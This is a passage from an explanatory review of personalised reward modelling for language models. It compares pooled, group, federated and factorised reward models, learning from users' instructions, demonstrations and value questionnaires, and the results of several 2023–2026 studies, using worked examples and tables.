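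How many groups to use depends partly on how much data is available. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of ways to represent disagreement, warn that dividing a population more finely is informative only if there are enough observations for each group. Group reward models also do not guarantee good responses for minorities. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, generates several responses to a prompt and judges each by comparing its reward with the others'. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that this comparison often loses the signal from differing preferences, and proposes comparing each reward with past rewards from users who have similar preferences.

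Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, question whether groups need separate models. They created 40 simulated users in four equal groups, which differed in whether they wanted elementary or PhD-level answers and whether they wanted humorous or serious ones. They then tested three starting points for training a reward model on each user's own comparisons. The first was a single model trained on all the data, pooled on a server. The second was a separate model for each group, using the true groups. The third was a model trained by federated learning, in which each user's device trains a copy of the model on that user's data and a server averages the resulting weights.

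| Starting model | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after ten steps of personal training |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled on a server | 50.45% | 52.15% |
| One per group | 92.20% | 91.45% |
| Federated average | 50.40% | 93.45% |

On average, the federated model began no better than a coin toss and ended slightly ahead of the group models. According to the researchers, all users agree on what distinguishes two responses, such as one being funnier, and disagree only on which is better. Averaging keeps the shared knowledge and cancels the opposing preferences, leaving a model that a little training can shift toward either preference. The ordinary pooled model was just as inaccurate, but its mistakes were harder to correct because it was far more confident. Its scores for the two responses typically differed by about 16 points, compared with 2.4 for the federated model.

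This is good evidence for a shared starting point, but not for using the shared model unadapted when groups want opposite things. Before any personal training, the federated model's accuracy ranged from about 20% for one group to about 80% for another. The ten steps were updates of the weights, not comparisons, and each simulated user had about 1,200 comparisons to train on. Equal group sizes also mattered, because when two groups had 15 users each and the others had 5, the averaged model leaned towards the larger groups and was harder to adapt for the smaller ones. Kim and colleagues propose detecting the groups during training and sampling users evenly from them.

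### The objection that nobody is average

Gârbacea makes the main case against pooling, arguing that a single reward model produces "preference mediocrity", a result that is suboptimal for nearly everyone. The harm also accumulates, since somebody may be in the minority on formality, detail and style at once. Suppose users split 60–40 on each of five independent qualities, and the model follows the majority on all five. Only 8% of users then get what they prefer on all five, and the average user misses out on two.

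Gârbacea also invokes Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of at least three options into one collective ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- The collective ranking is transitive: if it places A above B and B above C, it places A above C.
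- If everybody prefers A to B, the collective ranking places A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on any other option.
- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

Majority voting shows the difficulty. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

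In the position paper, Gârbacea acknowledges that Arrow's theorem doesn't transfer directly to reward models. The theorem is about rankings of separate options, while RLHF combines people's choices probabilistically and optimises a continuous score. Gârbacea uses the theorem to motivate a weaker claim, that every way of combining differing preferences involves a value judgement.

That weaker claim is correct. Pooled Bradley–Terry training always produces a transitive ranking, because it gives each response one number. But it breaks the condition about other options, which is why adding a third response could reverse the order of two others in the earlier example. Park and colleagues avoid Arrow's result by estimating a numerical reward for each person and then combining the numbers:

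combined reward = (1/α) · log(average of e^(α · reward)).

As α approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. A very negative α makes it the reward of the worst-off person, and a very positive α the reward of the best-off. If 70% of users are Anas, the average favours A, with 1.52 against 1.32 for C. The worst-off rule favours C, because A gives the Bens only 0.4. The developer has to choose α, because the mathematics does not determine the right value. Any choice of α also requires rewards that are comparable between people, which are hard to get from simple choices between responses.

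Combining preferences also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues describe a rule that protects dissenters by weighting each answer by the lowest support anyone reports for it. Suppose one rater supports the first of two answers at 60% and everyone else supports it at 20%. Honest reports give that answer a combined 33%. If the lone rater claims 87% support, the result rises to the 60% that rater wanted, however many others disagree. Users whose feedback shapes only their own model have no such reason to exaggerate.

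### What a defender of pooling can answer

Nearly everyone wants more accuracy and clarity, so shoe size is a poor comparison for those qualities. Where tastes do differ, following the majority on five qualities disappoints the average user on two, but any other fixed combination would disappoint that user on more. Personalisation also requires value judgements. New users need a default, and a blended estimate pulls everyone towards a population mean, so somebody still has to decide whose preferences make up that default.

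Some of the evidence against pooling is evidence about who supplied the feedback. Gârbacea cites findings that the opinions models express are closer to those of liberal, educated, Western people, and that models describe weddings in Western terms. The pooling view recommends recruiting a wider range of raters, which directly addresses this problem. But it would not help people who are still in the minority in a fair sample. If 70% of users are like Ana, Ben gets A however carefully the developer chose the raters.

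Gârbacea also considers the argument that current models are good enough because hundreds of millions of people use them effectively. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never tried a personalised alternative, and that overall satisfaction can hide poor service to minorities. Participants in PRISM-X tried both side by side, without knowing which was which, so the small average difference answers the point about alternatives but not the one about minorities. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which two equal groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second gets the overall rate of 50% exactly right, even though it is badly wrong about both groups.

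The defender has a stronger reply to the claim that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off (a Pareto improvement). That may be true with plentiful feedback. But by the calculation above, after ten comparisons even the best blend is a worse guess than the population mean for nearly half of users, because it treats some of the noise in their answers as unusual tastes.

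Ben can also get B instead of A from a pooled model that follows instructions well, whatever most other people prefer. He can add a sentence to his prompt asking for the likely causes and the next tests.

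## View two: users should say or show what they want

Ben's one sentence may give the system more information than dozens of comparisons. Suppose answers can vary in 20 qualities, and Ben cares about two of them and may want either more or less of each. There are 760 such combinations, and he can name his in a few words, "more medical detail, less small talk." If he always picked the response that suited him better, ten well-chosen comparisons could in principle identify his combination, since each would halve the number of candidates. If he picks it only 73% of the time, each answer carries about a sixth as much information, and the system needs about 60 comparisons.

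Users can specify what they want in words, as numerical weights, through samples of their own work, or by filling in a questionnaire. All of these methods reduce the need for comparisons. But they depend on users knowing what they want, and on the model acting correctly on what users provide.

### Instructions and memory

The simplest way for users to say what they want is a standing instruction, which assistants such as ChatGPT let them save. Ben would then have to ask for causes and tests only once. Instructions can also express conditions that a fixed set of weights cannot. Ana can ask for gentle answers about her health and exact ones about her taxes, so her two sets of tastes aren't averaged into one.

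An assistant can also build a memory by storing facts from past chats and adding the relevant ones to the prompt. Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, tested how this affects advice. They wrote 10 fictional user profiles and 30 requests for advice on topics such as health, money and parenting, and gave the requests to five language models with and without facts from the profiles. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. With memory, all five models gave more useful answers and less harmful or sycophantic advice. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's usefulness score rose from 3.22 to 3.72 out of 5, and its share of sycophantic answers fell from 7.3% to 1.3%.

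However, the models also made things up more often with memory, in between 3.7% and 11.7% of answers, compared with 1% or less without it. They also pointed out fewer relevant facts that they were missing, partly because memory had already supplied some of them. But the fabrications support Litvak and Liu's explanation that a model with a few details about someone behaves as though it knows the person well.

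Their remedy is to give the model a list of areas of a person's life, such as health, finances and family roles, each filled in or marked as unknown. In one test, a 67-year-old man in remission from prostate cancer asked for help with a letter telling his doctor that he was refusing vaccines. With ordinary memory, Claude mentioned the cancer and wrote the letter anyway. With the list, it first asked about his oncologist. Across the five models, the list cut fabrication to between 1.7% and 4.0%, but it made the models slightly less useful because they asked more questions before answering. Since the users were fictional, the test can't show how many questions real people would put up with.

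### Profiles that a model writes

Users who don't want to describe their tastes can have a language model write a profile from their past comparisons. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) does this in three stages. A model first reasons about why the user might have made each choice. It then condenses that reasoning into a description of the user, called a persona. Finally, the method selects the user's most informative past choices and puts them in the prompt with the persona. Along the way, the method can check its explanations against the comparisons, because a good explanation of someone's tastes should predict which response that person picked.

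*Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) uses similar reasoning but applies it to both responses in a pair. A model infers what sort of person would prefer each one, including the one the rater rejected. In ordinary training, the rejected response is only an example of what to avoid. Here the model can also learn from it how to answer a different kind of user. In the running example, A suits someone who is frightened and B suits someone who wants to prepare for an appointment, whichever one the rater chose.

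*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also expresses a user's preferences in ordinary language. It optimises the step that infers those preferences instead of fine-tuning a separate model for each user.

A profile inferred from ten comparisons can't contain more evidence about the user than the comparisons themselves. Any extra accuracy comes from what the language model has already learned about which tastes tend to go together, which helps with typical users but can mislead with unusual ones. If Ana picks a short, warm answer, she may like warmth or brevity, or she may have been in a hurry, and the model will tend to record the most common explanation. Cleo, who likes empathy and precision equally, could end up with a profile that is fluent and worded with confidence but doesn't describe her, though she could at least correct it if the system shows it to her.

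### Giving the system weights

Instead of describing their preferences in words, a user might set the trade-off weights directly, perhaps by moving a slider from "empathetic" to "precise". The system then has to produce a response that matches those weights.

The options lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where improving one quality means worsening another. An answer that is both colder and less precise than another available answer is not on the front, and nobody who cares about these two qualities should want it. The best answer on the front depends on how much the user values each quality.

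The most direct approach is to train a separate model for each setting of the weights. The developer scores each quality with its own reward model, adds up the scores using the chosen weights, and trains a language model on the total. The number of models grows quickly with the number of qualities. If the weights add up to 1 and move in steps of 0.1, two qualities require 11 models, three require 66 and four require 286.

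Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, found a much cheaper approximation. They train only one specialist model per quality, all from the same starting model, and then average the specialists' internal weights, the numbers set by training. With specialists θ₁ and θ₂, the model for a particular user is

λ · θ₁ + (1 − λ) · θ₂,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the user's trade-off. Four qualities need four training runs instead of 286, and changing λ takes no further training.

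Averaging the weights of two good language models could easily produce a bad one, because a model is not a linear function of its weights. Rame and colleagues hypothesised that a blend scores at least as well on every quality as the corresponding average of the specialists' scores. If one specialist scored 2 for empathy and 0 for precision and the other did the reverse, the halfway blend would score at least 1 on both. They argue that this holds because the specialists begin from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it, and they note that it fails for models trained from scratch.

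They tested the idea on LLaMA-7b, a small language model from 2023. In one experiment, the models summarised news, and one reward model focused on completeness while another focused on factual accuracy. The blends scored above the straight line between the two specialists, as the hypothesis requires. Their front was also close to that of models trained separately for each weighting. The researchers measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. For news, the area was 0.367 for the blends and 0.340 for the separately trained models. For summaries of Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for the blends and 1.186 for the separately trained models.

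These are good results for so little training, but no users took part, and reward models did all the scoring. In the test of a conversational assistant, the researchers used four reward models that all judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how their developers had built them. Blending such similar models is easier than blending one that rewards kindness with one that rewards precision.

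Developers can also train a single model to respond to the weights. During training, they draw weights at random, include them in the model's input, and score the response with those same weights. The model learns to behave differently when the input reads "empathy 0.8, precision 0.2" than when it reads the reverse. This avoids averaging internal weights, but one model has to learn the whole range of behaviour.

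### A compromise that no weighted sum selects

Adding up weighted scores has a weakness that more training can't fix. In the running example, response C scored 1.1 for both empathy and precision. Suppose instead that C, still the best available compromise, scores only 0.8 on each. A response's loss is its shortfall from the top score of 2, divided by 2. A then has losses of 0 for empathy and 1 for precision, B has 1 and 0, and C has 0.6 and 0.6.

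| Response | Loss in empathy | Loss in precision | Weighted sum at equal weights | Largest weighted loss at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weaker C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If a user gives empathy a weight of w and precision the remaining 1 − w, the weighted sum of losses is 1 − w for A, w for B, and 0.6 for C. The smaller of w and 1 − w is never above 0.5, so A or B always beats C. No slider position produces the compromise, C, even though it is on the Pareto front (A is less precise and B is less kind). Moving the slider from w = 0.49 to w = 0.51 also switches the user abruptly from B, which offers no comfort, to A, which has no medical detail.

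Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, whose method learns starting models shared by similar users, aim for a different target. They multiply each loss by its weight and minimise the largest of the results:

minimise max(w · loss in empathy, (1 − w) · loss in precision).

At equal weights, this gives 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C, so the user gets C, the compromise. The same is true for any w between 0.375 and 0.625. Outside that range, the user clearly favours one quality and gets A or B.

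Whether C is the right answer depends on the person. If Cleo's satisfaction is a weighted sum, as the earlier sections assumed, C would give her a reward of 0.96 while A and B would each give her 1.2, so the system should not show her the compromise. The second rule suits someone who finds an answer useless if it fails badly on either quality, however good it is on the other. Two people could set the slider to the same position and want different answers, so a system needs to know how a user combines qualities as well as how much each one matters to them.

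### Learning from samples and edits

Someone who struggles to describe a good email can often write one. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduces DITTO, a method that learns from fewer than ten such demonstrations. That is too few for ordinary training, so DITTO turns them into a larger set of comparisons.

The developer first fine-tunes the model briefly on the user's texts. The model then writes several responses to the same prompts, and the developer pairs each response with the user's own text, labelling the user's text as better. With seven demonstrations and ten responses to each prompt, one round produces 70 comparisons without further work by the user. DPO, which trains directly on comparisons, then moves the model towards the user's texts and away from its own. The improved model writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

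Of the comparisons, 70% set the user's text against the current model's output, and 20% set it against output from earlier rounds. The other 10% treat output from a later version of the model as better than output from an earlier one. A later version can be worse in a particular round, but the researchers found that the models tended to improve. When they generated all the responses at the start instead of during training, the win rate in one test fell from 70.1% to 57.3%.

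The first test of DITTO used seven texts from each of 20 writers of emails, blog posts and news articles. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like the writer. Mistral 7B, a small open model, won 77% of its comparisons after DITTO training. GPT-4 itself, with the same texts in its prompt, won about 59%.

Then they recruited 16 people through Twitter, many of them PhD students with experience of writing prompts. Each participant wrote two sample emails for each of two tasks, and could start from a GPT-4 draft. The participants then compared emails that different systems wrote for two new tasks, without knowing which system wrote which.

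| System | How it learned what the user wanted | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B with DITTO | Training on four samples, with generated comparisons | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B with ordinary fine-tuning | Training on four samples | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 | Four samples in the prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 | Instructions that the user wrote and revised | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 | No information about the user | 27.3% |

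Four samples were therefore enough for a small model to beat a much larger one at this task. The participants' judgements are also better evidence than GPT-4's. However, people would send these emails under their own names, so they mostly want the emails to sound like them. DITTO assumes that a person's own text is the best possible response, which is a poor assumption when Ana asks about a blood test, because she can't write an explanation that she doesn't yet understand.

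Shaikh and colleagues also tested how many comparisons were needed to match four demonstrations. One of the researchers supplied the demonstrations and then judged 500 pairs of responses. When the pairs came from the original model, training on all 500 brought the model no closer to DITTO's result. When they came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, matching DITTO still took more than 500. This was a preliminary test with a single user who had helped to design the method, so the ratio of comparisons to demonstrations is unreliable. More generally, choosing the better of two responses reveals little about what a user wants if neither resembles it, which explains why training on the original model's pairs failed.

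Each additional demonstration helps less. In the tests on authors, going from one demonstration to three raised performance by about 12%, and going from three to seven raised it by only a few points more. Training on seven took 15 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. The trained models also lost some general abilities and often refused to write programs. The researchers solved this by switching off the user's adapter for requests that didn't need it.

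Editing takes less effort than writing from scratch, and users may do it anyway as part of their normal work. Participants who started from a GPT-4 draft changed nearly half of it on average. Shaikh and colleagues treat an edited draft as a demonstration. They also describe a method by Gao and colleagues that infers written principles from a user's edits and adds them to the prompt. A principle such as "leave out the greeting" can apply to many kinds of writing, whereas a model trained on a person's emails mostly learns how they write emails.

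### Questionnaires about values

The best answer to some requests depends on deeper priorities than length or tone. A person who asks whether to leave a secure job for a risky one may need different advice depending on how much they value security and achievement. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) measures such priorities with Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, which is well established in psychology. Each of its 57 items describes a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. The answers produce scores for 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and care for others. The scores are relative to the respondent's own average, so someone who gives high ratings to everything doesn't appear to value everything more than other people do.

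For each request, a language model rates how relevant each value is, at 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies each rating by the user's score for that value and picks the two values with the highest products. Suppose a user scores 1.5 on tradition, 0.8 on achievement and −0.6 on power, and the request's relevance ratings for them are 0.5, 1 and 1. The products are 0.75, 0.8 and −0.6, so the system would instruct the model to emphasise achievement and tradition and to play down power. The researchers also tried strengthening the instruction by altering the model's internal activity while it writes, or with an adapter trained to express each value.

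They took 152 deliberately varied profiles from a survey of 959 Americans and had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answer requests in which values conflict. GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. In the table, agreement is the correlation between the ranking of values by these ratings and the user's own ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Another model, GPT-4o, rated the reasoning out of 5.

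| Information or training | Agreement with the user's values | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 value scores | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Values selected for the request | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and altered internal activity | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and trained adapters | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details were almost useless here, which favours asking people about themselves over guessing from the groups they belong to. The full profile worked less well than a few relevant values, so a longer description of the user is not necessarily better. Personalisation also helped people who most valued power, status or wealth, but agreement with their values stayed lower than for most other people. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the cautious, helpful manner that models learn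 in ordinary training. If so, that training makes some people's stated values harder to serve than others'.

None of these figures measures whether the 152 people would have liked the answers. The researchers didn't ask users whether an answer reflected their values, because people's opinions of an answer also depend on its other qualities. Instead, they asked 51 people to rate from 1 to 6 how strongly answers expressed particular values. Selecting values for the request raised the ratings of the chosen values from 4.44 to 4.62. The increase is statistically significant, but it is a small one for a reader to notice. The researchers didn't include the adapters, the strongest method, in that check, so the adapters' effect on human readers is unknown.

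### Can people say what they want?

Shaikh and colleagues' email study only weakly supports their conclusion that users struggle to put preferences into prompts. DITTO did far better than the participants' own instructions, but it also involved training a different model. The closest comparison is between GPT-4 with the user's instructions, which won 60 of its 128 comparisons, and GPT-4 with the user's samples, which won 66 of 128. GPT-4 with no information about the user won only 35 of 128. These participants could evidently say something useful about what they wanted, although people with less practice at writing prompts might do worse.

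Even fluent users can ask only for what they have thought of. Ben knows that doctors order further tests, so he can ask about them. A user who has never seen an assistant state how confident it is may not think to ask for that, but might recognise its value at once when comparing responses.

What people say may also differ from what they choose. In PRISM, participants' survey answers were only weakly linked to the reasons they gave for their choices, which may be a sign of this. Ana might ask for precise answers because she thinks she ought to want them, then pick the comforting one every time. A system that follows only her request will disappoint her, but it can't follow only her choices without ignoring that request.

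A system can combine what users say with the comparisons they make. In the earlier case, a weight varies across people with a variance of 0.25, and the population mean is as accurate as 16 of the user's comparisons. Suppose that guesses based on what people say about themselves have an average squared error of 0.1, a typical miss of about 0.3. Such a statement is as accurate as 40 comparisons. If its errors are independent of those in the comparisons, combining it with ten comparisons reduces the error to 0.08, compared with 0.154 when the same ten are combined with the population mean. If people describe themselves so poorly that the error stays at 0.25, the statement adds nothing to the population mean. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the email study measured which outputs people preferred, not how accurately they could state a weight.

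Asking users for numerical weights raises a further difficulty, because weights have no natural scale. A reward model's scores depend on how consistently its raters chose. Suppose that, when comparing two answers, raters pick the more precise one 95% of the time and the more empathetic one 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these rates into score gaps of about 3 and 1, so a user who sets both weights to 0.5 has in effect made precision count three times as much. The developer can rescale both sets of scores to cover the same range, but then the meaning of "0.5" depends on which responses the developer used to measure the range. The rule that minimises the largest weighted loss has the same problem, since it compares one quality's losses with another's.

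The best reply is that users don't need to interpret the numbers. They can move a slider, read what comes out and stop when they like it, as people adjust the bass on a stereo without knowing the units. Rame and colleagues' method suits this because it can produce models for many settings without retraining. They propose choosing among the blends by trying them on sample prompts, but a user who reads several outputs and keeps the best is making comparisons again.

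*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* uses comparisons for this reason. In its method, UserAlign, the model generates a fixed pool of responses and the system asks the user to compare a few pairs until it can pick one response, so the user does not have to write a preference down. If the user's answers are reliable, a simple knockout among eight responses takes seven comparisons, however many qualities the responses differ in. Ana would have to start again for her next question unless the system can carry over what it learned from her choices.

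## View three: people differ along a few dimensions that a few comparisons can locate

Ana's choices can carry over to her next question if the system stores them as weights on qualities that any answer can have. To do that, it must first know which qualities divide people, and it can learn this from other users' comparisons before Ana arrives. It then only has to find out where she stands on each one. Researchers call this approach reward factorisation, and they write a user's reward as

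r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y),

where φ₁ to φ_d are reward functions that all users share, and w_u is user u's own short list of weights. Ana's and Ben's rewards have had this form all along, with empathy and precision as the two shared functions. Here, though, no developer has to name the functions and no user has to set the weights, because the system can infer both from comparisons.

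### What a short list of weights makes possible

The final layer of an ordinary reward model typically has thousands of weights. Suppose Ana makes 20 comparisons and the system fits 4,000 weights to them. The earlier formula for the smallest possible standard error, 2√(d/n), gives 28, which is far larger than the 0.8 difference between Ana's and Ben's weights. Countless settings of the 4,000 weights would reproduce all 20 of her choices, so those choices can't show which setting is right.

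With ten weights and 20 comparisons, the smallest possible error per weight is 1.41 if each comparison tests only one weight, or about 0.45 if well-balanced pairs test all ten at once. Even an error of 0.45 is too large to measure the weights accurately, but the comparisons would begin to separate people whose tastes clearly differ.

The thousands of other weights are still in φ, but they are learned from other people's comparisons. This reduces the number of comparisons needed from each person only if a few shared functions capture most of what people disagree about, which is an assumption about people that can't be proved mathematically.

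### How PReF learns the dimensions

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, built a complete system on this assumption and called it PReF. It starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, in which each cell records which response the user preferred. Behind each choice lies the gap between the two responses' rewards for that user. For the three answers about the blood test, the gaps are:

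| User | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.60 | 0.68 | −0.92 |
| Ben | −1.60 | −0.92 | 0.68 |
| Cleo | 0 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Cleo's row is the average of Ana's and Ben's because her weights are the average of theirs. This would hold for any number of columns. If two weights describe everybody, each row is a mixture of two basic rows, and a system that has those basic rows needs only a new user's proportions to predict all of that user's choices.

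PReF has to recover the basic rows from noisy choices because nobody can observe the gaps directly. It begins with singular value decomposition, a technique that finds the few patterns whose mixtures best reproduce a table. This gives rough weights for each user and rough scores for each pair. PReF then trains a neural network to produce those scores from the text of the prompt and response, so it can score responses that were not in the table. Finally, it adjusts the network and the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.

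Skipping straight to the last step is possible in principle, but training from a random start can settle on a poor solution because the weights and scores multiply each other, so the best value of each depends on the other. When Shenfeld and colleagues left out the decomposition, results varied much more from run to run, especially for new users. Doubling every score and halving every weight also leaves all predictions unchanged, so a penalty on large weights is used to keep the scale of both from drifting.

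For the same reason, the learned functions don't have to match qualities people have names for. One function might contrast warm, brief answers with cold, long ones, and another might contrast warm, long answers with cold, brief ones. Together they would predict choices just as well as separate functions for warmth and length. The researchers therefore asked GPT-4 to label the main directions of variation after training. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which were close to the traits the researchers had used to create their simulated users.

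### How PReF places a new user

For a new user, PReF keeps the shared functions fixed and fits only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution, so it avoids the difficulties of the training stage. The penalty on large weights still applies and pulls the estimate towards zero, meaning no preference, whereas the blend described earlier pulls it towards the population mean. The weight on a dimension that no question has tested therefore stays at zero, even if nearly everybody likes more of that dimension.

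PReF chooses its questions to reduce its uncertainty about the weights as fast as possible. Write z for the difference between two responses' scores on the shared functions. After some answers, the system computes a matrix

H = sum over past questions of p(1 − p) · z zᵀ, plus β times the identity matrix,

where p is the predicted probability of the user's choice and β comes from the penalty. The sum is the Fisher information from before, extended to several weights at once. The uncertainty about a new pair is then proportional to √(zᵀH⁻¹z), which is large when z points in a direction that past questions have barely tested.

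Suppose the system has asked four questions about empathy alone, each with both answers about equally likely, and β is 0.1. The entry in H for empathy is 4 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the entry for precision is 0.1. A pair of responses that differs by one unit of empathy has an uncertainty of 0.95, compared with 3.16 for one unit of precision, so the next question should be about precision. PReF can generate the two responses to compare, moving one up by half a unit in the chosen direction and the other down by half a unit. In one test with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

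Once the system has the weights, it can use best-of-N sampling or steer the language model towards higher scores as it generates text. Neither method requires retraining the model.

### Ben's weights in four comparisons

Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's weights each add up to 1.2. If the system has learned that this holds for everyone, it can locate a new user with one number, the weight on empathy, which lies between 0 and 1.2 (Ben's is 0.2).

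Each question below offers a warm answer that is 2 points better on empathy and a precise answer that is better on precision by the amount shown. A user who answered without noise would pick the precise answer if their empathy weight were below the dividing point. The system sets that point in the middle of the remaining range.

| Question | Lead in precision | Dividing point | Ben's choice | Range left for his empathy weight | Chance he makes this choice |
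|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.600 | Precise | 0 to 0.600 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.300 | Precise | 0 to 0.300 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.150 | Warm | 0.150 to 0.300 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.225 | Precise | 0.150 to 0.225 | 52% |

Three answers narrow his weight to a range 0.15 wide, and a fourth narrows it to 0.075. The middle of the final range is 0.19, which is very close to his true weight.

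But as the dividing point approaches Ben's true weight, the two answers appeal to him almost equally, and under the Bradley–Terry model his choice becomes nearly a coin toss (last column). He would make all four of these choices only 13% of the time.

If a system allows for noise, its estimate from the same four answers is less certain. Suppose it starts by treating seven weights, from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2, as equally likely, and multiplies the probability of each by the chance that a user with that weight would have answered as Ben did. The average weight is then 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so Ben's weight is still very uncertain.

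Even so, the system has enough information to answer his question about the blood test, since choosing a response can take far less information than measuring a person's taste. B is the best of the three responses for anyone whose empathy weight is below 0.54, and the system now gives an 89% probability that his weight is 0.4 or less.

### PReF with simulated and real users

Most of Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments used simulated users, because PReF needs several people to judge the same pairs of responses. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so their judgements don't overlap. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o play the participants, using their survey answers, and collected 50 simulated judgements for each of 2,262 prompts. For a second dataset, called Attributes, they gave GPT-4o two traits at a time, such as concise and formal, drawn from seven pairs of opposites. This produced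 84 simulated users, who each judged 100 pairs of responses.

With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF scored 10 to 15 percentage points higher than a pooled model at predicting that user's choices, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A reward model trained only on one user's answers needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF. On the PRISM data, with 40 answers per user, adding shared functions beyond about six brought little further gain. The figure of six is for GPT-4o's imitation of the participants, which may be simpler than the participants themselves.

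In one test, learning from a few comparisons worked better than following users' stated preferences. Responses that followed the instructions PRISM participants had written for an assistant beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF's responses did so 76.7% of the time after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. Language models made those comparisons and judged the responses, so this is weak evidence that the participants themselves would rank the two methods the same way.

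The researchers also recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons and learned the volunteer's weights from the answers. In the other 15, volunteers compared GPT-4o's default response with a personalised revision of it, without knowing that the purpose had changed. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The paper's abstract mentions 10 answers per user, but this test used 15.

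This result is encouraging, especially because the shared functions came from the simulated users in Attributes and had to transfer to real people. But the volunteers were few and similar to one another, and all the responses were single paragraphs. In the paper's breakdown of 25 participants, some preferred the personalised response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

The comparison also mixes the effect of personal weights with the effect of choosing among many revisions. GPT-4o revised its default response many times with random traits, and PReF picked the revision that suited the volunteer best. A pooled reward model picking from the same revisions might also have beaten the default. The study didn't include that condition, so it can't show how much of the 67% came from the personal weights.

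### Learned dimensions and named ones

Two other teams proposed the same formula at about the same time. One called its method LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling. As Lee and colleagues present it, a user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The method therefore can't represent a dislike of humour with a negative weight and needs a separate function that rewards seriousness.

The other team's paper, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the shared functions have to be learned from data that records who chose what. The team created users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Giving each new user personal weights on the internal features of an ordinary pooled reward model did not improve its predictions of their choices. Functions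 learned with the raters' identities predicted about 70% of new users' choices from ten examples. Pooled training had apparently discarded the information that distinguished these users.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten examples in a prompt, did no better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair, because a fondness for adverbs is an unusual preference and a language model could probably predict real people's preferences more easily.

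Barreto and colleagues also worked out how a developer should spend a fixed budget of comparisons. Suppose m raters make n comparisons each. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on the whole population is at most

√((W/n + B)/m),

where W is how much the error varies within one rater's comparisons and B is how much the average error varies between raters. More comparisons per rater shrink only W, so the limit never reaches zero unless the number of raters grows. If W and B are equal, 10,000 comparisons from 10,000 raters give a limit about one-seventh as large as 100 comparisons from each of 100 raters. In practice, developers also need enough comparisons from each rater to learn anything about that rater's weights.

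FaST, by Thonet and colleagues, starts with named dimensions. GPT-4o reads a fixed questionnaire and all its possible responses, but nobody's answers, and proposes 20 features, such as how playful a response is. A small language model then rates every response on each feature from 1 to 5, so only the weights on the features depend on the user.

The researchers built two datasets to test it. DnD has ten characters from a fantasy game who choose among three actions in each of 129 situations, and ELIP has eight users who choose among four explanations for each of 100 questions. GPT-4o made all the choices. The table gives the percentage of choices that each of the two models predicted correctly. Both used the same small language model, Phi-4-Mini.

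| Model | DnD, training | DnD, new situations | ELIP, training | ELIP, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Full reward model for each user | 96.0 | 63.9 | 99.6 | 72.0 |
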